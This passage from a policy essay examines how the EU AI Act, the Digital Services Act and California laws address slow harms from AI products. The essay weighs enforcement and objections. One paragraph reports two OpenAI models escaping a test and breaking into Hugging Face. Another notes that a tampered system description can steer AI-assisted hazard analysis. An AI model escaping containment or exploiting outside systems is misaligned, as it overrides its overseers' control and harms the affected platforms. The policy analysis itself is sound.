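| EU AI Act: monitor products after sale | Providers of high-risk systems, mostly from December 2027 | Partly |
| EU Digital Services Act: assess risks and give researchers data | The largest online platforms and search engines | Yes |
| California SB 53: report critical safety incidents | Developers of the most capable models | No |
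| California SB 243: report on crisis referrals, from July 2027 | Operators of companion chatbots | Only in part |

The first duty is the broadest. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which Uuk and colleagues quote, includes foreseeable negative effects on public health, and according to the Act's preamble, such risks can arise at any point in a model's life. But the definition covers only risks specific to the most capable models, so a company could argue that it excludes isolation, since a much weaker chatbot would isolate people just as much.

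In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can comply. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks and keep monitoring their models after release. Unintended isolation doesn't fit any of the four well, so a company would examine it only after deciding for itself that the risk was systemic.

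The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to outcomes such as a death, serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights. A suicide after months of conversation could therefore qualify, but a widower no longer calling his friends would not, even if a million people did the same.

Post-market monitoring is better suited to slow harms. Providers must collect data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and analyze how it interacts with other AI systems where relevant. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for AI used in hiring, education and credit from August 2026 to December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Even then, a vendor will monitor only its own product, so it won't know whether the applicants it rejected found work through a competitor. AI systems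 that give general advice mostly fall outside the high-risk categories.

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess their risks every year, including serious effects on users' mental well-being. Approved researchers can request internal data to study these risks, so outsiders could examine a harm that the company had not looked for. The company can ask to change a request that would expose trade secrets. These duties apply to an AI assistant only if the European Commission designates it, or a part of it such as its search function, as one of these platforms or search engines.

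The Californian laws cover a narrower range of events. SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines critical safety incidents in terms of catastrophic harm, stolen models and loss of control. SB 243 will require companion chatbot operators to report how often they referred users to crisis services. Researchers could follow that number over time, but a rise might reflect more distress, better detection or more users. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, focuses on severe incidents, as SB 53 does.

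No one is responsible for managing some hazards. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish settings by who governs the agents. A company that runs every agent can test and stop them all. If several companies share a marketplace, its operator can set common rules. On the open internet, no one has authority over all the agents, and failures can appear across the whole population. The two booksellers whose agents drive up a price are in this last setting, because each can inspect only its own agent.

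### Enforcement so far

The European Commission has had real powers over general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its AI Office sent developers their first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

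Incidents have attracted much of the attention. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Regulators who can miss a break-in at a well-known company are unlikely to notice a gradual fall in how often people see their friends.

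### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to looking for these hazards is that it takes several weeks of engineering time, which is little to Google but a lot to a company of five people. Language models could do some of the work, but *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools and found new hazards, such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis toward the wrong conclusion.

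Delaying release also keeps a useful adviser from people it could help. Staged release solves much of this problem, because people can use most of the product while the company tests the feature it is worried about. The problem is harder to avoid when effects are slow, because no company will hold back a feature for ten years to find out whether junior lawyers still learn to draft. Some studies therefore have to continue after full release, with a group that agrees to go without the feature.

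Monitoring could also become surveillance. To enforce the constraint in H-1 for every user, the company would have to track 50 million people's social lives, which many would consider a greater harm than the one it was trying to prevent. An analyst can list this harm as one more loss, as Rismani and colleagues did with patients' privacy. The 20,000 volunteers in the staged release would be enough to measure an average effect, although monitoring only a sample can't protect a particular user who is in trouble.

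The hardest objection is that regulators may be unable to verify that companies have met these duties. A company can report that it looked for harm and found none, and a weak study makes that result more likely. With 100 people in each group, the loneliness survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about four points, but it would probably miss a one-point shift. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), too few to repeat every company's research.

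Before release, a company could give regulators a monitoring plan that states which outcome it will measure, how small an effect it wants to detect and how many people it will follow. A regulator can judge in an afternoon whether such a study could detect an effect that small. Independent researchers with access to the data could then check some of the results. These checks would not catch a company that chose to study the wrong outcome, which is one reason to ask users and outside experts first what hazards they foresee.

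These burdens are easier to justify if they vary with the product. In *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) proposed to the Council of Europe that every AI project begin with a short risk analysis to determine how much further assessment and public consultation it needs. Li and colleagues apply a similar principle to accumulative harm. A translation app might then need only a brief hazard analysis, while the adviser would need a staged release and a study lasting at least a year.

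Before release, requirements can reasonably be based on a product's intended use, but afterward they should follow what people actually do with it. Otherwise, companies could avoid the heavier requirements by describing an adviser as a productivity tool. Usage records can show what people do with a product without identifying anyone. If people have millions of conversations about divorce with a tool sold for writing emails, its maker should have to produce the evidence expected of an adviser.
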